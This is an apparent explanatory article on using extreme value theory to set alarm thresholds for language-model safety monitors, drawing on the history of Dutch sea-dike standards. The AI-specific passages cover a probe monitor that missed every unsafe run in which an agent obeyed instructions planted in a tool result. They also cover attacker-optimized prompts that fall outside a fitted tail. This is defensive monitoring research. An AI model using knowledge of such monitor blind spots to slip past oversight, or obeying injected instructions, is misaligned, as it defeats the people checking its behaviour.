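# Extreme value theory for setting alarm thresholds on AI failures that have never been observed

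## How an alarm threshold can reach beyond the recorded data

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a dataset and with even larger values that have not been recorded. Its best-known use is in flood defence. An engineer has perhaps a century of tide readings and must build a dike that the sea will overtop less than once in several thousand years, so the readings alone cannot determine how high the dike must be. Insurers, banks and weather services face the same kind of problem, as do people who run automatic alarms on computer networks or language models.

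In an automatic alarm system, a monitor gives each input, output or time step an alarm score, with higher scores for more suspicious or more severe cases. An operator sets an alarm threshold, and the monitor raises an alarm whenever a score exceeds it. Operators usually pick a threshold that few recorded scores have reached. This is sound practice as long as the record includes the kind of failure the alarm is meant to detect.

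Suppose a company runs an assistant, built on a language model, that can access customers' files. The company fears that a reply will give one customer's file to another. A monitor scores every reply before it is sent. The company has 10,000 scored replies from a trial, and staff have read them all and found no such failure. It now expects to send a billion replies and must decide where to set the alarm threshold.

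### Two questions behind one threshold

The company may be asking how high harmless scores go. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless replies that score above the threshold and trigger the alarm. If that rate is one in a million, reviewers will have about 1,000 false alarms to read over the billion replies. The 10,000 trial scores are the right data for this question because they all came from harmless replies.

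The aim may instead be to estimate how likely severity is to reach the failure level. This requires a different kind of score, one that measures how near each case came to the failure and has the failure itself at a known point on the same scale, as with the height of water against a dike. For language models, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) uses the elicitation probability p, the probability that a given prompt makes the model produce a specified behaviour, and converts it to the score −log(−log p). A prompt that produces the behaviour once in a thousand tries then has a lower score on the same scale than one that produces it half the time.

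People often answer the false-alarm question and believe they have learned something about missed failures. They have not, and the definitions show why. For an alarm threshold t,

false-alarm rate = P(score > t, given that the case is harmless)

miss rate = P(score ≤ t, given that the case is a failure)

These are probabilities under two separate distributions, and the company has data from only one. A leaked file may read much like any other file, in which case the leaking reply gets an ordinary score and a threshold set at one in a million misses nearly every failure. Or leaks may have obvious marks and score far above everything else. The 10,000 trial scores would look the same either way. The company can be certain only that raising t to reduce its reviewers' workload never lowers the miss rate.

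Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found this problem in real monitors. In one test, an agent (a language model that acts through software tools) read a tool result in which an attacker had planted instructions, and the monitor used the model's internal activations to predict whether the agent would carry them out. The monitor's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe run scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, was about 0.92, which is good by the usual standard. But when Gao set the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, the monitor caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe run. This could happen if 8% of harmless runs scored above every unsafe run and the other 92% scored below every unsafe run. The AUROC would be 0.92, but a threshold that only 5% of harmless runs exceed would be higher than any unsafe run's score.

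Gao set thresholds for 10% false alarms, but they gave 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases because the calibration set, the recorded scores used to set the thresholds, did not match those cases. The false-alarm rate also depends on whether one counts individual scores or whole tasks. If each score has a 5% chance of a false alarm and a task produces ten independent scores, about 40% of harmless tasks will trigger a false alarm. Similarly, a company that sends fifty replies per conversation and wants one false alarm in a million conversations needs a false-alarm rate of about one in fifty million replies.

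### What zero failures in n trials can establish

The trial did produce one piece of evidence about the failure itself, namely that it did not happen in 10,000 replies. If each reply fails independently with probability p, a clean run of n replies has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that leaves a clean run at least a 5% chance solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the answer is

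p ≈ 3/n

When no failures occur in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications, and described it as a good approximation for n above 30. The rule also applies to Gao's monitor, which detected none of 38 unsafe cases, so its detection rate is below roughly 8% with 95% confidence.

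The company's bound is 3 in 10,000, or 300,000 leaked files over a billion replies. The problem is how wide a range this leaves, since the clean trial is also compatible with no leaks at all. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) tabulates the chance of a clean run at different true failure rates. With 10,000 trials and a true rate of one in 10,000, a tester sees no failures 36.8% of the time. At one in 100,000, the figure rises to 90.5%, even though a model with that rate would leak about 10,000 files in a billion replies.

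The expected number of failures is the number of uses times the failure probability. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses this formula as a first approximation for independent uses under fixed conditions, and excludes adaptive or adversarial behaviour from its scope. Test results are often not independent, because prompts usually come in families of paraphrases, and a model that handles one paraphrase well tends to handle the others well too. Kaur gives the standard correction, which divides the nominal number of trials by 1.9 to get the effective number when families have ten members and a correlation of 0.1 within each. The company's 10,000 replies would then count as about 5,300, and the bound would rise to nearly 6 in 10,000.

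Developers' reports often omit information a reader would need for any of this. In its audit of such reports, *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found one result that counted repeated runs of a single task, another that counted tasks with up to thirty attempts at each, and a third in which the number of attempts varied from 5 to 30 depending on the task's difficulty. None of these counts can be used as n in the bound without further justification. A "0%" with no denominator is worse, because it could be a nonzero rate rounded down.

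Bayesian statisticians object that an upper bound is a poor basis for a decision, and prefer to combine the clean record with a prior distribution for p. That helps if the prior holds real information. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that priors meant to express ignorance can disagree with one another. They do in the company's case, where the estimate depends heavily on the prior because the data contain no failures. A uniform prior gives an expected failure rate of about one in 10,000 after the trial, or 100,000 leaks in a billion replies. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for expressing ignorance, gives half that.

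Whatever the prior, the bound holds only for the kind of input in the test. Kaur gives an extreme example in which all the harm comes from a type of prompt that hardly occurs in the test set but makes up almost all later use. In that case, a clean test places no bound on the failure rate in use.

### Why counting stops at the largest score

For false alarms, the company has data from 10,000 harmless replies. The obvious method is to sort their scores and find the level that the desired share of them exceeded, which statisticians call an empirical quantile. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, this is the score that 100 replies exceeded, and the estimate is decent. For a rate of one in a thousand, the estimate depends on only ten replies. For a rate of one in a million, 10,000 replies are too few for this method, because only 0.01 of a reply would be expected to exceed the threshold.

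The estimated share of scores above a level falls in steps of one in 10,000 and reaches zero at the largest recorded score. The estimate is also zero for every higher threshold, so it can't distinguish between them. In *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017) reject the empirical method because it assigns a probability of zero to unprecedented events.

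The company could put the alarm threshold at its largest harmless score. If old and new scores are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution, the next score is the highest of the 10,001 with probability 1 in 10,001. That means roughly 100,000 false alarms in a billion replies, a hundred times the number the reviewers agreed to. Conformal prediction bases its guarantees on the same ranking argument. The 3/n arithmetic also applies here. A threshold at the largest of n independent harmless scores has a false-alarm rate below 3/n with 95% confidence, so certifying a rate of 5% takes 59 harmless cases and certifying a rate of one in a million takes about three million. Gao applied the rule strictly and set no threshold in one of the four test settings, which had only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration, too few to certify even a 10% rate.

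Checking three million replies may not be feasible. With only 10,000, an analyst has to assume something about how scores thin out above the highest one recorded. Extreme value theory makes an assumption about the tail alone. A normal distribution fitted to all the scores would also give an estimate for any quantile, but the fit would depend mostly on the thousands of scores in the middle, which carry little information about the highest ones. In extreme value theory, two limit theorems determine which shapes the tail can have.

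### The theorem on maxima

Let F(x) be the probability that a single score is at most x, and let M be the largest of n independent scores. M is at most x only when all n scores are, which has probability F(x)ⁿ. This formula is exact but not much help, because F is unknown for the extreme scores that matter here. In 1928, Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett studied what distribution M approaches as n grows, once M is shifted and rescaled by amounts that depend on n. Boris Gnedenko proved their result in general in 1943.

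A case that one can do by hand shows the idea. Let the scores follow the exponential distribution, so that P(score > x) = e^(−x). Subtract ln n from the maximum. Then

P(M − ln n ≤ x) = (1 − e^(−x)/n)ⁿ → exp(−e^(−x)) as n grows

The maximum drifts upwards like ln n, and its scatter around that moving point settles into a fixed form. By the theorem this is typical. If there are constants a (positive) and b, which may depend on n, such that (M − b)/a approaches any limit distribution not concentrated on a single point, then that limit must be, up to shift and scale,

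G(x) = exp(−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ)), wherever 1 + ξx > 0

When ξ = 0, the formula means exp(−e^(−x)), the limit in the exponential example. The number ξ is the shape parameter, and its sign determines which of three kinds a tail is. The last column of the table shows how a typical maximum changes when the number of scores grows a hundredfold, using the simplest case of each kind.

| Shape parameter | Tail | Common distributions | A hundred times as many scores |
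|---|---|---|---|
| ξ > 0 | heavy: P(score > x) falls like x^(−1/ξ) | Pareto, Student's t | multiplies the maximum by 100^ξ, or 2.5 for ξ = 0.2 |
| ξ = 0 | exponential-like | exponential, gamma | adds 4.6 times the scale |
| ξ < 0 | ends at an upper limit | uniform, beta | shrinks the gap below the limit, by a factor of 2.5 for ξ = −0.2 |

For heavy tails people often quote the tail index, 1/ξ, the power at which the probability of large values falls.

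The conditions are that the scores are independent, that they share one distribution, and that suitable constants exist. Most continuous distributions in a textbook meet the last condition, but some discrete ones, such as the Poisson and the geometric, do not. The problem is worse if a monitor grades replies in whole numbers from 1 to 10, because with enough replies the maximum is 10 and there is no tail to study.

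### The theorem on excesses

Using only maxima discards most of the data. The company's 10,000 scores yield one maximum, or a handful if the company splits them into blocks and takes the maximum of each. Guus Balkema and Laurens de Haan in 1974, and James Pickands in 1975, found a companion result that uses every high score.

Choose a base threshold u, high up but with a good number of scores above it. It is a tool for fitting the tail, and no alarm sounds there. Call each score above u an exceedance, and the amount by which it is above u its excess. As u rises towards the top of the distribution, the excesses approach the generalized Pareto distribution:

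P(excess > y, given an exceedance) → (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

For ξ = 0 the right-hand side is e^(−y/σ). The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess and changes with the choice of u. The shape ξ is the same number as in the theorem on maxima, and the excesses of a distribution have such a limit exactly when its maxima do. When ξ is negative, the formula reaches zero at y = σ/|ξ|, so no score can exceed u by more than that.

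For exponential scores, the result holds at every u without taking a limit. The chance that a score already past u also passes u + y is e^(−(u+y))/e^(−u) = e^(−y), whatever u is. Other distributions come close only high in the tail. Both theorems describe limits, but the company has only 10,000 scores. *Weak Signals and Heavy Tails* (Clémençon and Sabourin, 2026) reviews what can be proved for finite samples. The error typically splits into a random part, which shrinks like 1/√k when the analyst keeps the k most extreme observations, and a systematic part, which comes from using a finite base threshold u and disappears only as u rises. Raising u reduces the systematic part but increases the random part, because fewer observations remain. Hydrologists have worked out most of the practical advice on choosing u.

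The systematic part can be large in quite ordinary cases. The normal distribution has ξ = 0 in the limit, but Schwarzer and Niekum point out that its tail is not exponential at any height reached in practice; it keeps bending downwards. Suppose harmless scores are standard normal and an analyst, trusting the limit, fixes ξ at 0 and fits an exponential tail to the top 2%. The fit puts the one-in-a-million level at about 5.7, while the true level is 4.75. An alarm set at 5.7 sounds for harmless replies about 150 times less often than intended, and it misses failures scoring between 4.75 and 5.7 that the correct threshold would catch. Leaving ξ free lets the fit take a slightly negative value and follow the bend, which is a good reason to estimate ξ even when the theory gives its limit.

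### The peaks-over-threshold formula

The excess theorem turns into an alarm threshold in three lines. To score above some level z, a reply must first be above u and must then have an excess of more than z − u:

P(score > z) = P(score > u) × P(excess > z − u, given an exceedance)

The first factor is one that counting can supply. If N of the n recorded scores are above u, it is about N/n. The second comes from the generalized Pareto distribution. With q as the false-alarm rate the company wants, the condition on z is

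(N/n) × (1 + ξ(z − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ) = q

Divide by N/n, raise both sides to the power −ξ, and solve for z:

alarm threshold = u + (σ/ξ)((qn/N)^(−ξ) − 1)

For ξ = 0 this becomes u + σ·ln(N/(qn)). Siffer and colleagues use the same formula in their alarm software. The whole procedure, which statisticians call peaks over threshold, uses the data to estimate the curve up to u, where observations are plentiful, and the theorem to extend it beyond u.

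The company has n = 10,000 scores, of which N = 200 are above the base threshold u. The fitted scale is σ = 1, and the company wants q = one in a million, so qn/N = 0.01/200 = 1/20,000. The alarm threshold is therefore the level that one in 20,000 exceedances would pass, but the company has seen only 200. For ξ = 0, this level is ln(20,000) ≈ 9.9 above u. The table repeats the calculation for two other shapes and two other rates.

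| Height above u for a false-alarm rate of | ξ = −0.2 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (the edge of the record) | 3.3 | 5.3 | 9.4 |
| 1 in a million | 4.3 | 9.9 | 31.2 |
| 1 in a billion | 4.8 | 16.8 | 139.3 |

At the lowest probability the recorded data cover, the highest estimate is about three times the lowest. At a probability of one in a million it is seven times the lowest, and at one in a billion it is nearly thirty times. With ξ = −0.2, the tail ends 5 above u, so the threshold barely rises however strict the company makes its target.

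The same equation can also be solved for the probability that a reply reaches a given severity. Suppose the score measures severity, the failure begins 12 above u, and the other numbers stay the same. If ξ = 0, a reply reaches that level with probability 0.02 × e^(−12), or about 120 failures in a billion replies. If ξ = 0.2, the figure is about 44,000 in a billion. If ξ = −0.2, the equation gives a probability of zero.

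Hydrologists and flood-defence engineers usually state such results as a return level, the value exceeded on average once in a stated period or number of observations. In the formula, the return level for m uses is the level for q = 1/m. It is more likely than not to be passed at least once in m uses. The chance is 1 − (1 − 1/m)^m, which Schwarzer and Niekum give as about 63% for large m. A company that will accept only a 5% chance over a million uses needs the return level for about 20 million, which for σ = 1 and ξ = 0 is 3 higher than the level for a million. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) treats the problem in this form, using the risk of a harmful answer to each query as the score and forecasting the probability that the worst of n future queries will pass a given level.

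All of this assumes that future scores, including the rare ones, come from the same distribution as the recorded scores. Schwarzer and Niekum examine what happens when that assumption is slightly wrong. A small class of inputs, such as prompts optimized by an attacker, may score far above the rest. If one input in 100,000 belongs to this class, a sample of 10,000 will contain none of them nine times out of ten. The fitted tail then describes only the ordinary inputs, and the forecast is too low. Using a larger N with the same 10,000 scores would not help.

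### How much rests on the shape parameter

The alarm threshold is more sensitive to some of the formula's four data inputs than to others. The count has little effect. If 230 scores had been above u instead of 200, the threshold for ξ = 0 would rise from 9.9 to 10.0. The scale matters more, but its effect is proportional, so a fitted σ that is 20% too high puts the alarm threshold 20% too far above u. With 200 excesses, σ is unlikely to be much further off than that. The analyst chooses the base threshold u, but if the tail is generalized Pareto, changing u also changes σ and N in ways that leave the alarm threshold nearly the same.

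The shape parameter ξ appears in an exponent, so a small error in it can move the threshold a lot. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) gives the standard error of the usual maximum-likelihood estimate as (1 + ξ)/√N. For N = 200 and a fitted ξ of 0, this is 0.07, so the 95% interval runs from −0.14 to 0.14. Over that interval, the alarm threshold ranges from 5.4 to 21.4 above u. The lower figure is about where the company's largest recorded score should be. Narrowing the interval to ±0.05 would take about 1,500 exceedances, or about 77,000 harmless replies at the same 2% rate, and the threshold would still range from 7.8 to 12.8 above u.

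Zhou ran 2,000 prompts through a small language model, scored each completion with the Detoxify toxicity classifier, and fitted the top 5%, the 100 scores above a cutoff u. The estimated shape was 0.69, with an interval from 0.24 to 1.00. Depending on which end of that interval is used, the threshold for a one-in-a-million level would be about 50 or about 52,000 times the fitted scale above u, even though the score cannot exceed 1. Adding noise to the model's inputs seemed to raise the shape by 0.28, which could be mistaken for a real change in the tail, but the difference fell to 0.009 with 30,000 prompts for each condition. A standard test of fit had not rejected the fits to the small samples.

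More data did not fix every problem in that study. Detoxify reports a probability, and the scores of clearly toxic completions cluster just below 1. For one model, Mistral-Nemo, Zhou fitted the top 1% of scores and got a shape of −1.01, which describes scores spread evenly up to an upper limit. Zhou then replaced each score s with log(s/(1 − s)), which removes the limit but keeps the completions in the same order, and fitted the top 1% again. The shape was now −0.18, and the new fit passed the goodness-of-fit test that the first had failed. An empirical quantile would have picked out the same completion on either scale, but an extrapolated threshold can differ, so the analyst has to choose the score's scale before fitting the tail.

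## Sea dikes in the Netherlands after the flood of 1953

On the night of 31 January 1953, a storm during a spring tide broke the sea dikes of the south-western Netherlands in 67 places, and 1,836 people died. Dutch engineers had traditionally built dikes about half a metre higher than the highest flood on record. At the Hook of Holland, where Rotterdam's shipping canal meets the sea, the record was 3.28 m above the national datum, from 1894. The 1953 flood reached 3.85 m there, so a dike built by this rule would have been a few centimetres too low. Within three weeks the government appointed a committee of engineers, the Delta Committee, to find a better rule.

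### A level for one flood in 10,000 years

The Delta Committee (1962) used flood levels at the Hook of Holland from 1859 to 1958. In that century the sea rose above 2.91 m seven times, above 3.00 m twice and above 3.28 m once. The committee was fairly sure that the chance of a flood above 2.91 m in any one winter was 7%, but it had almost no observations of much higher levels.

Pieter Wemelsfelder, a government engineer, had suggested a way to go further in 1939. He plotted how many times a year high tide passed each level, with the frequencies on a logarithmic scale, and the points lay close to a straight line. A straight line on such a chart means an exponential tail, the case ξ = 0. The mathematician van Dantzig (1956), in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, whose group at the Mathematical Centre in Amsterdam advised the committee, gives a line fitted to storms that had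 followed the more dangerous paths:

level in metres = 2.03 − 0.75 log₁₀ p

Here p is the probability that the sea exceeds a given level in any one year, and it falls tenfold with each additional 0.75 m of height. According to the line, the sea exceeds 5.03 m in one year in 10,000 and reaches the 1953 flood level in about one year in 270.

Voorendt (2015) explains in *The development of the Dutch Flood safety strategy* that the committee based its own figure of 5 m on the weather rather than on a fitted line. If the 1953 storm had met the highest tide of the season, the water would have stood 0.44 m higher. A worse storm track would have added 0.30 m, worse timing 0.21 m, and resonance in the North Sea 0.20 m. Together these add 1.15 m to the 1953 level of 3.85 m, which makes 5 m. The committee knew that a stronger storm could exceed this level, so it asked how often the sea would reach 5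 m. Its chart extends the line above 3 m in several ways, all compatible with the record. The committee chose one on which 5 m has a probability of one in 10,000 a year, or about 1% a century. The Mathematical Centre, whose own estimate of the level with that probability was 5.13 m, called 5 m "not entirely unacceptable" but on the low side.

Estimating the height of a one-in-10,000-year flood from a century of tide records is a hundredfold extrapolation, as is the company's estimate of a one-in-a-million rate from 10,000 scores. The committee's final report discusses the uncertainty openly. However, *The 1953 Great Flood*, a textbook chapter on the disaster, quotes historians who found that the committee agreed to leave methodological uncertainty out of its report to the minister, partly because it feared the public would misread statements about very rare floods.

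### What a higher dike costs and what it saves

A probability of one in 10,000 still needs a justification. Van Dantzig looked for the dike height that minimizes the sum of building costs and flood losses. The simplest version of his calculation has three parts.

Raising the dike by X metres costs I₀ + kX, where I₀ is the cost of starting work at all and k the cost of each metre. Let p₀ be the yearly probability that the sea passes the present dike. With an exponential tail, the raised dike has a yearly flood probability of p₀e^(−αX), where α measures how fast floods thin out with height. A flood destroys everything behind the dike, worth V, so the expected loss is p₀e^(−αX)V a year. At an interest rate r, a fund that covers this loss every year for ever needs a capital of about p₀e^(−αX)V/r. The total is

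cost(X) = I₀ + kX + p₀V·e^(−αX)/r

The first variable term grows with X and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero gives k = αp₀V·e^(−αX)/r, and therefore

X = (1/α) ln(αp₀V/(rk))

Round numbers close to the paper's are p₀ = 1/250, V = 10 billion guilders, k = 40 million guilders per metre, r = 2% and α = 3 per metre. With these values, the fraction in brackets is 150, so X = ln(150)/3 = 1.67 m, and the yearly flood probability falls to one in 37,500.

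| Dike raised by | Building cost without I₀ (million guilders) | Capital to cover floods (million guilders) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 m | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| 1.67 m | 67 | 13 | 80 |
| 2 m | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| 3 m | 120 | 0.2 | 120 |

At the optimum of 1.67 m, one more centimetre costs 400,000 guilders and saves the same amount in expected losses. When construction and expected losses are added together, a dike 0.67 m too low costs about 59 million guilders more than the best one, while a dike 0.67 m too high costs only about 15 million more. An engineer who is unsure of the numbers should therefore build higher.

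An operator can choose an alarm threshold t in the same way. False alarms are like building costs, a steady price for protection, and misses are like floods:

cost(t) = (cost per false alarm) × false alarms(t) + (cost per miss) × misses(t)

A lower threshold corresponds to a higher dike. At the best threshold, a small increase would save as much on false alarms as it would add in losses from misses. Suppose a false alarm costs the company 5 euros of a reviewer's time and a missed file leak costs it 500,000 euros. Then raising the threshold saves money only if it removes more than 100,000 false alarms for each extra miss. Van Dantzig could calculate both sides of the equivalent trade-off for dikes because tide levels and dike heights are measured on the same scale. The company can do so only if its score measures severity, or if it has some other estimate of its misses.

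Most of the inputs appear only inside the logarithm, so large errors in them change the dike height little. Doubling V raises the dike in the example by 0.23 m. The height is more sensitive to the tail parameter α, which also appears outside the logarithm, and lowering α from 3 to 2.6 raises the dike by 0.20 m. The most contentious input, the value of a human life, is inside the logarithm. Van Dantzig could find no defensible price for a life and tried doubling the material losses instead, which for the flood of 1953 works out at about a million guilders per death (his paper's figure of 100,000 is an arithmetical slip). He thought that the responsible authorities, not scientists, should choose that factor.

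The full model also includes growing national wealth and dikes that sink by perhaps 0.7 m a century. With every constant at its most unfavourable plausible value, it gave a height of 6.73 m. Van Dantzig considered that too pessimistic and suggested about 6 m. According to Voorendt, the economic optimum had a flood probability of one in 125,000 a year. The committee kept 5 m for the coast of central Holland, reasoning that a sea slightly above the design level would not immediately break the dike and destroy everything behind it. For the south-west and much of the north, where it judged less was at stake, it accepted a probability of one in 4,000, about two and a half times that for central Holland.

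### The re-analysis of 1993

The committee had asked for its levels to be checked as records grew longer. In 1984 the statistician Laurens de Haan, one of the discoverers of the theorem on excesses, joined a group from the Mathematical Centre's successor, the weather service and the public works department to check the levels. Dillingh, de Haan and colleagues (1993) reported the statistical work in *De basispeilen langs de Nederlandse kust*, and van Urk (1993) summarised the results in a final report with the same main title.

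The group used high-tide readings from five main stations. It used readings from 1887 to 1985 at the Hook of Holland, and from 1932 onward at the two stations affected by the closing of the Zuiderzee, a large inlet. It kept only readings from the storm season, corrected old ones for the rise of the mean high tide, and removed those that depended on one another. Its preferred method did not assume a particular type of distribution. The table compares the resulting one-in-10,000-year levels, in metres, with the committee's levels and with those from exponential tails fitted above three different base thresholds.

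| Station | Delta Committee | Exponential, low base threshold | Exponential, base passed 5 times a year | Exponential, base passed once a year | Re-analysis, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flushing | 5.65 | 5.45 | 5.80 | 5.45 | 5.40 ± 1.40 |
| Hook of Holland | 5.00 | 5.20 | 5.20 | 4.80 | 5.00 ± 1.90 |
| Den Helder | 5.05 | 5.45 | 5.15 | 4.50 | 4.25 ± 1.00 |
| Harlingen | 5.80 | 7.20 | 6.70 | 5.70 | 4.60 ± 0.80 |
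| Delfzijl | 6.40 | 7.65 | 7.50 | 7.00 | 6.00 ± 1.50 |

At the Hook of Holland, the estimate was exactly the committee's 5 m, but the interval runs from 3.10 m to 6.90 m, so the match offers limited reassurance. With an exponential tail and a low base threshold, the 95% interval would have been only about ±0.60 m. Van Urk warns against preferring a method because its interval is narrower. Adding assumptions narrows the interval because it leaves out the doubt about the assumptions themselves.

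The main assumption is the value of the shape parameter, ξ. *Extrapolatie van de waterstand in het Waddengebied*, a note on extrapolating water levels in the Wadden Sea, calls the uncertainty undesirably large when ξ is left free. On the Holland coast and at Flushing, ξ = 0 nearly reproduces the re-analysis. At Harlingen and Delfzijl, the observations bend downwards from the exponential line, as they do when ξ is negative. Van Urk attributes the bend in the Wadden Sea to its shallowness. In a moderate storm, the wind raises the thin layer of water very effectively, but in a severe storm the water is deeper and the wind raises it relatively less.

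Even at the Hook of Holland, the estimate of extreme sea levels depends heavily on ξ. Van Urk estimates that the sea passes 2.35 m once a season on average and 2.98 m once in ten seasons. Extending a tail through these two points puts the level passed once in 10,000 seasons at 4.19 m if ξ = −0.1, 4.87 m if ξ = 0, and 6.03 m if ξ = 0.1. About a hundred seasons of records give about a hundred exceedances of 2.35 m, and with that many the standard error of ξ is also about 0.1.

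At the four long-running stations that the group compared, using only records from 1932 onward lowered the estimates by 0.30 to 0.60 m, so the group added 0.55 m to its results for Den Helder and Harlingen. It also simulated severe North Sea storms with a model of water movement to find what levels at other stations would accompany 5 m at the Hook of Holland. Van Urk combined the two kinds of estimate according to their uncertainty and proposed keeping the level at the Hook of Holland at 5.00 m and lowering the one at Harlingen from 5.80 m to 5.00 m.

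More years of data have not changed the estimate for the Hook of Holland much. Voorendt describes a 2014 peaks-over-threshold analysis in which Henk Jan Verhagen fitted an exponential tail above 2.25 m to 150 years of storms and got 4.84 m.

### Choosing the base threshold

At Harlingen, the exponential estimate fell by 1.50 m as the base threshold rose, because the low threshold had included many ordinary storm tides, whose slope differs from that of extreme ones. Raising the base threshold reduces this bias, or systematic error, but increases variance, or random error. The best base threshold is roughly the lowest one above which the generalized Pareto distribution fits.

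Hydrologists often look for it on a mean-excess plot. For each candidate level u they average the excesses. If the tail is generalized Pareto above some level u₀, with scale σ there and ξ below 1, the average excess above any higher u is

mean excess = (σ + ξ(u − u₀))/(1 − ξ)

This is a straight line in u, with slope ξ/(1 − ξ). It is flat for an exponential tail, rises for a heavy one and falls for one with an upper limit. The analyst picks the lowest u above which the plot is straight. Points at the right-hand end average only a handful of observations, so the plot fluctuates in the region the analyst wants to read.

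To make a parameter-stability plot, the analyst instead fits the distribution at every candidate threshold u and plots the estimated ξ and σ − ξu, both of which should stay constant once the model holds. The analyst then takes the lowest u after which both stay level, within their intervals, as the base threshold. Neighbouring points share most of their data, so a long flat stretch is weaker evidence than it seems, and two analysts may choose different thresholds from the same plot.

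Automatic rules can make that choice, but they do not solve the problem. The simplest rule keeps a fixed share of the data, as Zhou did with the top 5% of toxicity scores. Another tests the fit at rising levels and stops at the first level that the test does not reject. With few exceedances, the test rarely rejects any level, and its result depends mostly on the many small excesses, while the extrapolation depends on the largest ones. A third kind of rule uses resampling to estimate the combined bias and variance, but the bias far beyond the record cannot be estimated from the data.

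### Betting against a threshold

De Vilmarest and Wintenberger (2025), in *Assessing Extrapolation of Peaks Over Thresholds with Martingale Testing*, judge a base threshold by how well the fitted tail predicts the largest observations. They fix ξ at 0 and fit an exponential tail above each candidate threshold. They then simulate the K largest values from the fitted model and compare them with the K largest observations in order, from smallest to largest.

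An imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets on whether the next simulated value will be too high or too low. Each round multiplies the capital by

1 + (γ − 0.5) × (simulated value − observed value)

where γ, between 0 and 1, is the gambler's bet. It starts at 0.5, which stakes nothing, and moves towards whichever side has been winning. If the model is right, the capital is a martingale, meaning that no strategy can expect to increase it. If the model keeps erring in one direction, the gambler learns this and gets richer. Suppose three simulated values are each one unit too high. The bets are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, and the capital grows to 1 × 1.25 × 1.4 = 1.75. If the errors are +1, −1 and +1, the gambler ends with 0.75. The candidate that leaves the gambler poorest becomes the base threshold.

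De Vilmarest and Wintenberger used the method in their winning entry to the data challenge of the 2025 Extreme Value Analysis conference. Competitors got four runs of a climate model, each 165 years long, and had to estimate how often three kinds of extreme rainfall occurred in fifty runs. Two of the three had not happened in the four runs, and the other had happened once. For the second and third kinds, the pair chose a threshold that only one day in 2,000 exceeded, which left about 120 exceedances in 241,000 days.

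The estimate was less accurate for the first kind of event, heavy rain at all 25 locations on one day. With K = 3, the score favoured either the level exceeded on 10% of days or the one exceeded on 0.5%. The pair rejected both because a Q–Q plot, which sets the model's quantiles against the observed values, looked bad, and they chose 0.1% by eye. They estimated 0.12 events per run, half the true figure of 0.24. The rejected levels would have given 0.22 and 0.26. The plot was misleading because it compares the largest observation with a quantile that the maximum tends to exceed even when the model is correct. For exponential data, the maximum exceeds that quantile by about 0.58 times the scale on average.

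The trial was small, with only three rainfall targets, and de Vilmarest and Wintenberger attribute part of their win to tailoring their intervals to the scoring rule. The choice of K strongly affected the scores. K = 3 gives only two real bets, too few to reject a model with any confidence, and each score depends on a single random simulation. The method is a promising way to compare thresholds, but a low score does not prove that the extrapolation is correct.

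### Intervals around a return level

The 95% interval for the 10,000-year return level at the Hook of Holland starts at 3.10 m. That lower bound would mean the sea passes 3.10 m only once in 10,000 years, but it did so in both 1894 and 1953. The interval is wrong to be symmetric, because the data rule out low return levels much more firmly than high ones. A low level contradicts floods that have happened, while a high one only requires floods that have not happened yet.

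Analysts have three common ways to compute such an interval. The delta method, which is unrelated to the committee, treats the return level as a function of σ and ξ. It combines the function's slopes with the standard errors and correlation of the two estimates to get a standard error for the level. The interval then extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimated level. The method is quick and always gives a symmetric interval, but it treats a curved relation as straight, which is a poor approximation when ξ is in an exponent.

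The bootstrap repeats the whole estimate on many artificial samples, drawn either from the recorded excesses or from the fitted distribution, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the range. This range can be lopsided, as it should be. But samples drawn from the recorded excesses never contain a value above the recorded maximum, and with few exceedances the upper end of the range tends to be too low.

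To find the profile likelihood interval, the analyst tests candidate return levels one at a time. For each candidate, the analyst considers only the pairs of σ and ξ that give exactly that level, and picks the pair that makes the data most probable. The interval contains every candidate whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the highest, which excludes levels that would make the recorded extremes very improbable.

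The company's 200 exceedances show the difference. Its estimated threshold for one false alarm in a million was 9.9 above u, with σ = 1 and ξ = 0. If the excesses follow the exponential curve closely, the three methods give roughly these 95% intervals:

| Method | Lower end above u | Upper end above u |
|---|---|---|
| Delta method | 4.3 | 15.5 |
| Bootstrap from the fitted distribution | 6 | 18 |
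| Profile likelihood | 6.4 | 21 |

The delta method's lower end is below 5.3, which is about where the company's largest recorded score should be. For a dike, the error at the upper end is more dangerous, because the symmetric interval stops well short of levels still consistent with the data. Profile likelihood is usually the best of the three methods for a long extrapolation, though all three assume the tail model is right and conditions stay the same.

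### From flood levels to flood probabilities

In the mid-1990s the Flood Defence Act turned the committee's approach into law. For each protected area, the Act set a water level that the dikes had to withstand, with a yearly probability of one in 10,000 for central Holland, one in 4,000 for the south-west and one in 1,250 along the upper rivers. In 2008 a second Delta Committee called for all diked areas to be made ten times safer.

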